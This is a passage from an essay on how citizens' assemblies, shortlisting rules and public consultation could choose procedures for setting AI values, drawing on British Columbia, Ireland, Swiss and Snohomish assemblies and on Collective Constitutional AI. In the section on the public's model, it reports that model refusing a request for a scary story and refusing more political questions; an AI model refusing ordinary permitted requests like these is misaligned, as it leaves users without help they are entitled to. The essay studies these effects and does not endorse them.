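Rival drafts give voters a choice, but a commission still has to pick the drafters, and specialists still write every text. Part of this work could go to a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Most members have no AI career or party ties to protect. But someone has to invite them, teach them and set the question they will decide, and a drafter who no longer controls the menu will try to influence those steps.

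### From the draw to the decision

Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the assembly's members by lot from those who volunteer, with quotas to make the group resemble the population in age, sex and region. Experts brief the members, who may also hold hearings for the public and interested groups. The members then work on proposals in small groups and vote on them.

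An assembly may write the options itself, choose among texts that others submit, or answer a question that someone else sets. Its role can change the result even if its members represent the public perfectly. Suppose an assembly of 100 exactly matches the electorate in the running example. If the drafter asks it to choose between S and the default, it picks S by 55 to 45, just as the public would. If it can compare all four options in pairs, it picks M. If it can choose only among submitted texts and nobody has submitted M, it picks L, one step below the median voter. Selecting members by lot therefore reduces the drafter's gain only if they can choose options the drafter left out.

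### How far the draw can miss the public

A real draw won't match the public exactly. In the running example, the public's median is at 4, with 45 percent of voters below 4 and 37 percent above it. An assembly of 101 people drawn purely at random has a different median if at least 51 members have ideals below 4 or at least 51 have ideals above it.

The expected number below 4 is 101 × 0.45, or about 45.5, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. A count of at least 51 is about one standard deviation higher and has a 15.6 percent chance. The expected number above 4 is only 37.4, so the chance of at least 51 there is under 0.4 percent. The two chances add up to about 16 percent.

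| Members | Chance that the assembly's median is not at 4 |
|---|---|
| 29 | 37% |
| 41 | 30% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 161 | 10% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% |

When an assembly of 101 misses, its median is nearly always at 3, one step away. The average error overall is about 0.2 steps, compared with the three steps a lone drafter can gain.

Stratification divides the population into groups and gives each group a fixed share of the seats. This prevents the draw from taking too many people from one group by chance, so it helps only to the extent that the groups disagree. Suppose organisers split the population into halves by education, and 60 percent of one half and 30 percent of the other have ideals below 4. The chance of a miss falls only from 16 to about 15 percent. A question about AI might divide people more sharply. If 85 percent of one half and 5 percent of the other had ideals below 4, the chance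 would fall to less than 5 percent.

Volunteering is a bigger problem, because most people decline. If the voters at 7 were twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up 54 percent of the volunteers, and the assembly's median would probably be at 7. A larger assembly would make this error more likely.

Organisers of a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those respondents also volunteered to attend for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that volunteers were more likely than survey respondents to have a university-level education (49.2 percent against 44.0) and less likely to place themselves on the right (6.8 percent against 11.2).

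A weighted draw moved the share on the right back up to 8.1 percent and overcorrected for education, to 37.5 percent. But the 734 were only a tenth of the people invited, and the organisers set no target for attitudes to AI. For a ratification vote, organisers should ask about these attitudes in the invitation and compare the answers with those from a separate survey with a higher response rate.

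### British Columbia's single recommendation

The Canadian province of British Columbia let an assembly send its own text to a public vote. The provincial Liberals won the most votes in 1996 but lost the election. They promised an assembly on electoral reform and set one up after they returned to power.

According to *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 1,715 of the 23,034 people who received letters responded positively. Staff drew a man and a woman from each of 79 electoral districts, then added two Aboriginal members because the draw had produced none. The chair brought the total to 161. Members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems between January and March 2004. In May and June they held 50 public hearings, at which 383 people gave presentations. They also received 1,603 written submissions. They deliberated from September to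 November, and only one member withdrew during the year.

They first agreed that an electoral system should provide proportional results, effective local representation and more choice for voters. They then built a detailed model of MMP, the proportional system that New Zealand had chosen, and another of the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members.

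| Question to members | Result |
|---|---|
| Which model would serve the province better? | STV 123, MMP 31 |
| Should the province keep its existing system? | No 142, yes 11 |
| Should the assembly recommend STV to voters? | Yes 146, no 7 |

In May 2005 the ballot asked only whether to adopt the assembly's version of STV. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports 57.69 percent in favour, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The law required 60 percent in favour, and majorities in 48 districts, to bind the government, and the existing system stayed in place.

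The assembly had as complete a monopoly over the ballot as an Oregon school board. Under its terms of reference, it had to recommend either the existing system or one alternative, so MMP never reached voters, although a fifth of the members preferred it to STV. The public might also have preferred STV to MMP, but voters could not choose between them on the ballot. In a ratification vote, an assembly should be able to send more than one procedure to the public.

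In the running example, a drafter who needs 60 percent of the vote must also win over the voters at 3, so the most she can pass falls from 7 to 5. But in British Columbia, the same 60 percent bar kept in place an electoral system that most voters had just rejected. A higher bar limits a drafter by making the default harder to replace, which isn't worth it if the default is bad.

Voters may have trusted the assembly without knowing much about STV. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012) reviews research by Cutler and colleagues that found two groups of supporters. The larger group needed to know that ordinary people had reached near-consensus through a fair process, while the smaller group needed assurance that the assembly's members were competent. Some scholars hoped that future voters could judge an assembly's process without having to judge the substance of its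 proposal.

Later votes make that look optimistic. When British Columbia voted on STV again in 2009, only 39.1 percent supported it, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005, 2009, 2018 electoral referenda*. The citizens' assembly's composition and process had not changed between the two votes. French suggests that the 2005 result may have owed much to voters' memories of two lopsided elections. An assembly's approval of an idealization procedure might likewise influence voters less than that month's news about AI, so they still need a ballot they can understand on its own.

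### Ontario and Ireland

Ontario copied the model, but its assembly of 103 citizens and a chair recommended a different system, MMP, in 2007 by 94 votes to 8. FairVote's *Ontario will vote on MMP* reports that the proposal needed 60 percent of the vote and majorities in at least 64 districts to pass. IRPP's *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation* puts support at 36.9 percent.

The two assemblies were chosen in much the same way and asked much the same question, but they recommended different systems by large majorities. Chance in who was selected is only one possible explanation, because the provinces had different political histories and the members had different teachers and heard different witnesses. Still, near-unanimity in one assembly doesn't prove that another would agree. Organisers of a ratification vote could run two assemblies separately and put both recommendations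 on the ballot if they differ.

In Ireland, assemblies only advise, and the government and parliament decide the wording that goes to voters. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended replacing a constitutional clause that prohibited abortion in nearly all cases with one that explicitly gave parliament power to legislate on it. The government's amendment gave parliament that power, and 66.4 percent of voters approved it in 2018.

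The government departed further from the advice of a later assembly. In 2021 its members recommended replacing a clause about women's life within the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government instead proposed that the state would "strive" to support care within families. About 74 percent of voters rejected that text in March 2024. They had various reasons, and the assembly's wording might have lost too, but it was not on the ballot.

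A developer or government with the same power over an idealization procedure could weaken it by changing a single verb. The assembly should therefore approve the final text and the ballot summary, and organisers should reconvene it if the eligibility test leads to changes.

### What organisers and experts can influence

Members who start with little knowledge depend on the people who teach them. Fournier and colleagues studied the Canadian assemblies and a Dutch one, and French reports that they found no perceptible staff bias in how the options were presented. They also thought it hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all. One of those colleagues, Kenneth Carty, had been the British Columbia assembly's chief research officer, so the favourable finding comes partly from someone whose influence was in question.

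That influence could have been considerable. According to the technical volume of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the chief research officer planned the teaching, recruited the people who ran the discussion groups, led members through their detailed deliberations and took the lead in drafting the reports. A person in that job could help one procedure for idealizing values just by explaining it better than the others.

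Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, gives the best case that the members made up their own minds. She attended all but one of the weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members, and she argues that they developed their own criteria from their experience as voters. Several expert panels in Canada had recommended MMP, and politicians were unpleasantly surprised when the assembly chose STV. The premier had also told his party's legislators to stay away from the proceedings.

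This is good evidence that neither politicians nor prevailing expert opinion dictated the result. It is weaker evidence that the assembly's own teachers didn't sway it, because members could reject the advice of outside panels and still follow a cue from someone they saw every other weekend. Only an experiment that gave similar assemblies different teachers could show how much the teachers mattered.

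The task also restricts what members can propose. British Columbia's terms of reference covered only how votes become seats. People at the hearings raised other concerns, including how parties choose candidates, but members could not make recommendations about these. If a ratification assembly had to choose the best idealization procedure, members who opposed all of them would have no way to recommend against them all. Its terms should let it recommend the default, reject every draft, or ask for a missing option.

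To limit the influence of any one teacher, each rival drafting body could choose some of the speakers and comment on the briefing papers before members see them. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses. After the hearings in British Columbia, members invited back the people who had argued best for different systems.

Taking part in deliberation may push members towards one of the options. In the running example, M relies on long deliberation by real people, much as an assembly does, so members who enjoyed the experience might favour M. The Swiss members ended by praising spaces of collective human intelligence such as their own assembly, and one of their proposals listed citizens' assemblies among the ways to supervise a national AI strategy. Organisers could check for this effect by asking members to rank the procedures before, during and after the process.

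### Two assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and paid for it together with a foundation. An association called Demoscan designed the process. The organisers chose AI as the subject but let the 40 members decide which issues mattered. Members identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five and wrote 20 proposals.

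The proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Members approved the exact French wording as staff edited it on a large screen. They had much more control over the agenda than British Columbia's members, but in four days they had time for only a sentence or two on each proposal.

In a closing survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. Yet a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and one proposal asked for lasting research funding and named EPFL as a possible recipient. That proposal may only reflect trust people already had in universities, since 57 percent of the survey's respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. But members can't easily notice bias in material they are seeing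 for the first time, so their high ratings are weak evidence that EPFL was neutral. On average, members also said they had become more favourable to AI. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether learning, the choice of speakers or the company of other volunteers caused the change.

According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), two councilmembers in Snohomish County, Washington, suggested the county government's own use of AI as the assembly's subject, and the council backed the plan by three votes to one. The organiser, a nonprofit programme called Civic Genius, said members would start with a blank page. The council was expected to explain which recommendations it would adopt and which it wouldn't.

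KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept steering them back to the official subject. The head of Civic Genius said that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. A few members wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. A ratification assembly could give a minority of members the formal right to attach an option or an objection without the facilitators' consent.

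Several members also objected that they could not question the county employees who would have to follow their rules. No county employee addressed the assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect its independence. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the government purchasing company Civic Marketplace, reports that the head of that company did speak. Keeping developers away from a ratification assembly would likewise prevent members from questioning them. It seems better to have developers answer members' questions in public, with their rivals present.

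Of the 40 people chosen, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. They passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 percent support. These included human control of final decisions, disclosure when residents are dealing with an AI system, and an oversight board. Several dozen others got between 50 and 80 percent, and the final report listed them as having broad support. A recommendation against using AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79 percent, which was 23 votes, one too few to pass, if all 29 people voted.

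A high bar like this is a bad way to choose a menu. In the running example, even M beats the default by only 76 to 24, so an assembly that shared the public's views and required 80 percent support would recommend nothing. High bars also favor statements that leave the hard choices unresolved. The one Snohomish recommendation with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution.

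### Frazier's council of 100 citizens

Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States, with 100 randomly selected citizens serving two-year terms. Before starting, they would spend three months learning about AI and about constitutions like Anthropic's. They would then choose three constitutions without writing any themselves.

The candidate constitutions would come from leading AI companies, a handful of nonprofit and university research groups, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would check submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave, but it would not choose among them. The selected constitutions would stay in place for two years, and later councils could keep, amend or replace them.

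To qualify a model for federal contracts, a company would have to train it on one of the three constitutions. A company could forgo those contracts and use a different constitution, but Frazier expects few to do so, partly because private customers might also come to prefer models that meet the standard.

This would combine open nomination, rival drafts and selection by lot, but the developer would make the final decision. Suppose the council chose L, M and S. A developer whose ideal is 9 would adopt S and gain three steps, the same as if it had written the ballot alone. The risk grows with every extra option on the council's list. For a ratification vote, the public should vote on the council's three choices and the default, and the developer should have to adopt the winner.

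CAISI could also influence the outcome even though it has no vote. It would probably have a central role in compiling the training material, which experts from government and industry would write. It would later assess the candidates, and if AI advanced enough to make a constitution inadequate, it could recall the council and suggest amendments. These jobs should be divided between at least two separate bodies. The companies' experts should not teach members how to judge candidates that include their own employers' drafts, unless rival drafters have equal time.

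Two-year terms would let members gain knowledge, but would also give lobbyists two years to work on 100 identifiable people, and winning over 51 of them would probably be enough. A ratification assembly that dissolves after choosing the menu would be harder to lobby. Its members should vote in secret, as members did in Snohomish, and the drafting bodies' rule on later jobs with developers should apply to them too.

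### Landemore's three tiers

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the whole world should have a say, and that there may be little time to arrange it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she sets out a three-tier plan in which each slower tier can correct the faster ones.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into an interim constitution within months, with separate results for each region so that an average doesn't hide disagreements. In the second tier, people would deliberate online, with AI systems as facilitators, to test the interim constitution and replace parts of it. In the third, countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly,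 ideally convened by the United Nations, would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. She also suggests that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies.

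Landemore recognises several weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. If one company's model wrote the only draft, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against. She would have several models debate instead, though she notes that a few companies would still control them all.

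The interim text would also stay in place if the later tiers ran late or failed to agree, so the companies that ran the first tier would have written both the first proposal and the fallback. An independent body should hold the raw answers and let other groups produce rival summaries from them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. A ratification vote fits that condition better than a consultation the companies run themselves.

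The plan would also need different questions. Asking people what AI should do for them collects their present wishes, but an idealization procedure needs their views on when an AI may depart from those wishes. A short exchange with a chatbot may not be enough to explain why anyone would want that. The second and third tiers fit the task better, because people there have time to hear objections and change their minds.

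### Could lay members write the procedure?

British Columbia's assembly is the most encouraging case. After 12 weekends of learning and deliberation, people with no special background had chosen an electoral system, the single transferable vote (STV), and worked out how to adapt it to the province. But Ireland and Australia had used versions of STV for decades, so members could read about how it worked and question people who had studied it. An assembly on idealizing values would have no working example to examine.

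Lay members can do the parts of the job that don't need expertise, such as deciding whose wishes should count, what should be off limits and who may inspect the result. They can also work through cases like Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the man he hates, since engineers have no special authority on whether an AI should follow Fred's present wish or his corrected one.

A rule for combining the wishes of millions of people can have flaws that even experts miss. Yudkowsky, for example, missed the risk of extortion that Cederborg found in one bargaining rule. It would be unreasonable to expect 100 assembly members who are new to the subject to write a rule without such flaws, or to notice when an expert helper had introduced one. If they wrote only the general principles, whoever completed the text would become the drafter.

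Members should therefore choose among complete drafts, but start work before the drafts are finished. They could agree on criteria first, as British Columbia's members did, and give them to the rival drafting bodies. Each body would show how its procedure handled the same set of cases and point out flaws in the other drafts. Members could send drafts back for changes, commission another if they all left out something important, and then decide which to put on the ballot.

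Assembly members would still know more than the voters. French points to a dilemma in Fournier and colleagues' book: if only long study produces a sound judgement, it is odd to let people who have not studied overrule it. Putting several procedures on the ballot partly answers this. The assembly would use what it learned to improve the options, and members could explain their preferences during the campaign, but voters could still choose an option that most members disliked.

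### Cost and time

Lang puts the British Columbia assembly's budget at C$5.5 million, or about C$34,000 for each of its 160 citizens. Members received C$150 per meeting day, or C$3,600 each over 12 two-day weekends. These payments made up about a tenth of the budget. Staff, travel, hotels and public hearings cost far more. Allowing for inflation, a similar assembly would now cost roughly C$55,000 per member, or C$9 million in all. That is less than the estimated US$10.5 million for three rival drafting bodies.

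Cheaper assemblies are common. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the cost at £150,000 to £750,000, depending on size, length and how much of the work happens online. For an assembly of 100, that is £1,500 to £7,500 per member. Snohomish paid its members $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour. By French's account, British Columbia's members gave at least 30 hours a month for most of a year. Few people with demanding jobs or young children could do that without proper pay and childcare.

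At British Columbia's cost per member, an assembly of 1,001 would cost about C$55 million. Its size would nearly eliminate the error from chance, which is usually only one step, but would not affect who volunteers. Organisers would probably do more good by spending the money on higher pay, repeated invitations and home visits to people who had not replied.

British Columbia's process took 20 months, from the first letters in September 2003 to the final report in December 2004 and the vote in May 2005. An assembly that chooses among drafts could be faster, because organisers could recruit and brief members while the rival bodies spend nine months writing. If members then took three months to question the drafters and decide, the menu would be ready after about a year. If petitioners also had to respond to the drafters' outlines, their texts would arrive after 16 months, and the assembly would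 need to meet again to consider them.

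## Cutting a long list of nominations to a readable ballot

If petitions are easy to qualify, 40 committees might each nominate a procedure. At 20,000 words apiece, reading them all would take about 56 hours at 240 words a minute, while reading four would take under six. Somebody therefore has to cut the list, and that person takes on the drafter's role. There are 9,880 ways to choose three nominations from 40, so the person choosing has more than 13 bits of influence by Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky would tolerate only 1.6 bits.

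### Panels, signatures and preliminary votes

An expert panel is quick and can read the full texts. But it is more dangerous than a biased eligibility checker, because it can exclude an option just by preferring others, while the checker has to find fault with it. New Zealand's flag panel, for instance, gave two of its four places to designs that differed only in colour. A citizens' assembly has the same power if it can choose freely.

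Organisers could instead shortlist the nominations with the most signatures. This takes no judgement, but it counts only first-choice support. Suppose the ballot in the running example has room for two nominations besides the default, and voters sign only for a procedure that matches their own ideal. S gets 37 signatures, L gets 21 and M gets 18. M misses the ballot, although it would beat both S and L, and L wins the vote.

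The result is worse if S's admirers nominate two nearly identical versions of it and sign both petitions. These then take both places, and one of them beats the default by 55 to 45. The drafter's gain returns to 3, even though anyone could nominate.

A preliminary vote lets people support nominations they would accept as second best. But if the vote is open to everyone, few people may take part, and organised groups will be overrepresented. A random sample of about 1,000 voters, paid to study the nominations for two days, would probably represent the public better. Organisers would still have to choose a rule for turning the sample's votes into a shortlist.

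### Giving each large group an option

The obvious rule is to keep the most popular nominations. Suppose 100 voters mark every nomination they would accept, and the ballot has room for three.

| Nomination | Whose wishes it counts | Votes from a camp of 60 | Votes from a camp of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Living people | 60 | 0 |
| B | Living people | 57 | 0 |
| C | Living people | 54 | 0 |
| E | Living people and future generations | 0 | 40 |
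| F | Every creature with wishes | 0 | 35 |

A, B and C get the most votes, so the camp of 60 fills the whole shortlist and the other 40 voters have no option they accept.

Proportional shortlisting gives each large group of voters an option it supports. With three places, each place stands for about 33 voters. A takes the first place, and the organisers set aside 33 of its supporters, who now have an option. That leaves 27 voters in the larger camp and 40 in the smaller, so E takes the second place. After the organisers set aside 33 of E's supporters, the last place goes to B or C. The result can depend on which of A's supporters the organisers set aside, so the rule also has to specify in advance how to choose them.

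E would still lose to A by 60 to 40 if nobody changed their mind. But the campaign might change some voters' minds, and they can't choose E if the shortlist has already cut it.

Proportional shortlisting can still leave out the pairwise winner. In the running example, only 18 voters rank M first, too few to secure one of two or three places on their own. Organisers could therefore reserve one place for the nomination that does best in two-way comparisons among the sample, and fill the rest proportionally. With two places, M would get the reserved one and then win the vote against whichever nomination got the other.

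### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

Anthropic ran the closest experiment to an open nomination followed by a cut in 2023, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from a written list of principles.

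Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The organisers influenced the result at every stage.

| Stage | What the organisers chose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Americans who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it | Excluded people new to the subject |
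| Starter statements | 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles | Showed early participants what a rule should look like |
| Moderation | Which statements to reword or remove | Left 275 statements |
| Selection | A measure of agreement across groups, with a cutoff at 95 ideas | Removed disputed statements |
| Merging | Which statements meant the same thing | Combined different ideas into one principle |
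| Rewording | Instructions for comparing two possible answers | Turned prohibitions into matters of degree |
| Training | No ranking of the principles | Left the model to resolve conflicts |

Many of these choices had practical reasons. In pilots without starter statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. Without the recruitment filter, the organisers got more spam.

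Huang and colleagues think the 21 starter statements probably made little difference, since they were a small share of the 275 statements. But at least nine of them appear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with other statements. Most of the nine are about avoiding harm, being helpful and treating people equally, so participants might well have proposed them unprompted. Only a second group given different starter statements could have shown whether the starters influenced the result.

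Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some that they thought a constitution could not put into effect. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a 2023 chatbot could not do but an AI agent with access to email could. Organisers should keep a record of what they reject and why, because an idea that is unworkable when they cut the list may be workable by the time the winning procedure takes effect.

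To select statements, the organisers used software to divide participants into two groups whose members voted similarly. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it by the estimated chance for the other group. If those chances are 98 percent and 40 percent, the score is 0.98 × 0.40, or about 0.39. This protects a small group from being outvoted by a large one that likes a statement much more.

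The cutoff was 0.723, or about 85 percent agreement in both groups. The organisers arrived at it by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the top public statements until they had the same number, not by deciding how much agreement was enough. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and training less likely to fail, but it also meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much the public could add.

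This selection rule would be a poor way to shortlist procedures, because it can leave out the disagreements that a ballot exists to settle. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither, because neither had enough support across the groups. That may be reasonable for a list of shared principles.

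### How the public's model behaved

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The models scored almost equally in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution emphasised.

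The public's model also reflected the political opinions of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more political questions, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model told one. The public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and people who agreed with that principle may not have expected it to make the model refuse requests for scary stories.

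Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle. The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour changed in the ways participants wanted.

### What the companies have done since

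After pilots with around 1,000 people, OpenAI's 2025 survey asked participants in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

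Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes for internal review, but OpenAI acknowledges it did not check the final proposals with participants. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its chain of command. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and businesses can't override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

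Anthropic has collected opinions on a larger scale, interviewing 81,000 Claude users about AI and surveying Americans. On most questions, the Americans' answers differed little by party, region or education. Anthropic has also consulted philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution.

In these exercises the public helped the companies revise their own texts but did not choose between rival ones. OpenAI had people judge particular answers instead of abstract rules, which is worth copying. If voters see how each idealization procedure handles a shared set of cases, each rival drafter should supply some of those cases, so that no company can avoid the ones its procedure handles badly.

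### A shortlist written by a language model

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) goes further by having a language model write the shortlist. People describe their opinions in their own words. The model then writes new statements and predicts how well each person would say a statement captures their view.

The method guarantees a form of representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, the organisers assign about *n*/*k* people to each statement. If everyone in a group of at least *n*/*k* people would rate some other statement that someone could write at or above a given level, at least one of them rates their assigned statement at or above that level too. With 100 people and five statements, this applies to any group of 20 or more.

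The model looks for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible with the statement. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, correctly predicted which of two ratings was higher about 87 percent of the time. A large population's opinions also won't fit into one prompt, but Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough if people's preferences have some structure. The sample size then depends on the number of statements and the complexity of preferences, not on the size of the population.

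In August 2024, researchers asked 100 Americans about abortion and had GPT-4o produce five statements. A new group of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well".

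A simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements directly, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. But this list left larger groups with a complaint, as up to nine people all gave the top rating to the same statement from the other list but not to their own, compared with five for the main method. Both numbers are well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, although the researchers could test only the statements they had.

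In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculate how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β points and the model's statements can fall short by δ points, the guarantee no longer covers differences of up to 2β + δ points. With an error of one point in each, a group could rate another statement three points higher, a large gap on a seven-point scale, and have no protection. This is the worst case, and the method did much better in simulations.

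Boehmer and colleagues also tested it on drug reviews and suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements they tried revealed a group that the shortlist had neglected, compared with 13 to 65 percent when they simply asked GPT-4o for a representative list. But GPT-4o also estimated how people would rate the statements, since the researchers could not ask the original writers.

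Idealization procedures are longer than the abortion statements, and most voters will be hearing about the idea for the first time, whereas most people already have an opinion on abortion. A model that wrote new procedures would also be a drafter, and its company might have its own procedure on the ballot. Organisers can avoid this by applying the same representation rule to the submitted nominations, using votes from the random sample instead of a model's predictions.

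If organisers do let a model add an option, they should follow Fish and colleagues' advice to "trust, but verify". People would vote on the model's options alongside those from participants, and organisers would adopt the list only if no large enough group preferred an option missing from it. The model's option should also pass the same eligibility test as the others.

### AI agents that stand in for voters

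Few people will read 40 nominations, but an AI agent could read them all and argue for its user's views. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such agents with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
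|---|---|
| The person discusses the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then discusses it with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI interviews the person and decides alone | 6.1 |

People preferred being represented by an agent to handing the decision to one AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. They also changed their views more when they took part, by 15.4 percentage points of the budget on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent represented them. This matters for a ratification vote because voters need to learn about the options before they choose.

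Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A person's influence over the shortlist could therefore depend on which company's agent they used and how well they instructed it.

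Agents may also agree too easily. Every one of 1,000 earlier discussions about rules for groups of AI agents ended at the first opportunity because the agents had already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because a budget forces people to give something up. Agents asked to shortlist procedures might similarly settle on vague texts that nobody objects to.

A safer use is to let each member of the random sample ask an agent which nominations come closest to their views and where those nominations differ. The member would then read the passages that differ and vote. An independent body should supply the agents, and members should be able to compare answers from more than one model.

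### When the model's values colour the summary

Using several companies' models may not remove a bias they share. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets for Spain and Germany and found a similar bias in all four. For Spain, the budgets from Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, had a correlation of 0.99. The paper attributes the bias to training data and warns that it could spread to public deliberation without users noticing.

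A summary can also distort the list by leaving things out. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) compared the topics in a summary of public statements with those in the originals.

| Topic | Share of statements | Share of summary |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% |

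Each sentence in a summary like this could be accurate, so someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a problem. Organisers can make the same comparison for a shortlist by labelling every nomination according to whose wishes it counts, how far it idealizes and what it puts off limits. The labellers should not know which nominations made the shortlist. Organisers should expect some differences, because one small group may submit many of the nominations. For the same reason, the votes of the random sample are a better standard than the number of nominations.

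### Merging procedures that look alike

Merging similar nominations shortens the list without rejecting any outright, and it keeps near-copies from filling the ballot. But it can change what people proposed. In Collective Constitutional AI, one participant wrote that AI should be used only as a tool for good, which restricts what people may do with it. The organisers merged this with statements that the AI should be "good oriented" and contribute to the good of humans. The resulting principle describes the AI's aims but no longer restricts its users.

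Rewording changed the meaning again. Participants had said that AI should never control humans. Under the final principle, the model should choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", even if both responses involve some control.

One slightly wrong principle out of 75 may not change a chatbot's behavior much, but a procedure for idealizing values is more sensitive to small errors. Suppose two nominations let representatives of different views bargain over the result. They differ only if bargaining fails, when one keeps the default and the other lets a randomly chosen representative decide. Someone skimming them might call them duplicates, but the second has the extortion flaw that Cederborg found.

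Merging two texts can also produce one that nobody nominated. If the texts differ in six clauses, there are 64 ways to combine them, and the committees have examined only the two originals. The merged text would need a new eligibility test, and people who signed for one of the originals would not have signed for it.

Organisers should therefore merge nominations only if both committees agree to the exact text. If they don't, the organisers could group the nominations and let the random sample choose which version goes forward. To decide whether two texts belong together, they could apply both to the same cases and ask the sample whether the differences in the results matter. Drafters would then gain little by submitting near-copies, and the organisers would not have to rewrite anything.

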